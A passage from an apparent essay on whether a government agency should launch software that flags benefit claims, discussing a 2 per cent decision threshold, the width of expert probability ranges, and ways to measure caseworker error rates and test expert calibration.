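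This reply is strong against people who reject numbers but still weigh costs and benefits. It is weaker against someone who would refuse the software because claimants have a right to their payments, since her decision doesn't depend on whether the chance is 1 or 3 per cent. The reply also shows only whether the agency is betting that the chance is above or below 2 per cent. If the experts' range runs from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the whole range supports a launch, so its hundredfold width doesn't matter. A range of 0.1 to 10 per cent is just as wide but doesn't settle the decision, and a single figure from the middle would hide that. The agency would do better to start in one district, where a fault would do less harm, and to record how strong the evidence is.

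Much of the dispute is about facts that an agency could collect. It could measure a, the rate at which caseworkers accept wrong flags, by inserting known wrong flags into their ordinary work, as the researchers did with cancers in the radiology practice, and withdrawing them before any payment stops. With 400 such flags, it would know that rate to within about five percentage points. It could measure e, the share of recommendations that are wrong, by reinvestigating a random sample. It could then follow the accepted errors in that sample to measure c, the share that someone catches.

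The agency could test the experts by asking them about smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as an hour's outage or a batch of duplicate flags. If they give 500 such events a 1 per cent chance each and about five happen, the agency has some reason to trust their estimates. If 25 happen, it should raise their other figures or widen the ranges. Accurate estimates for small failures would still be only indirect evidence that the experts can judge the likelihood of a fault that stops every payment in the country.
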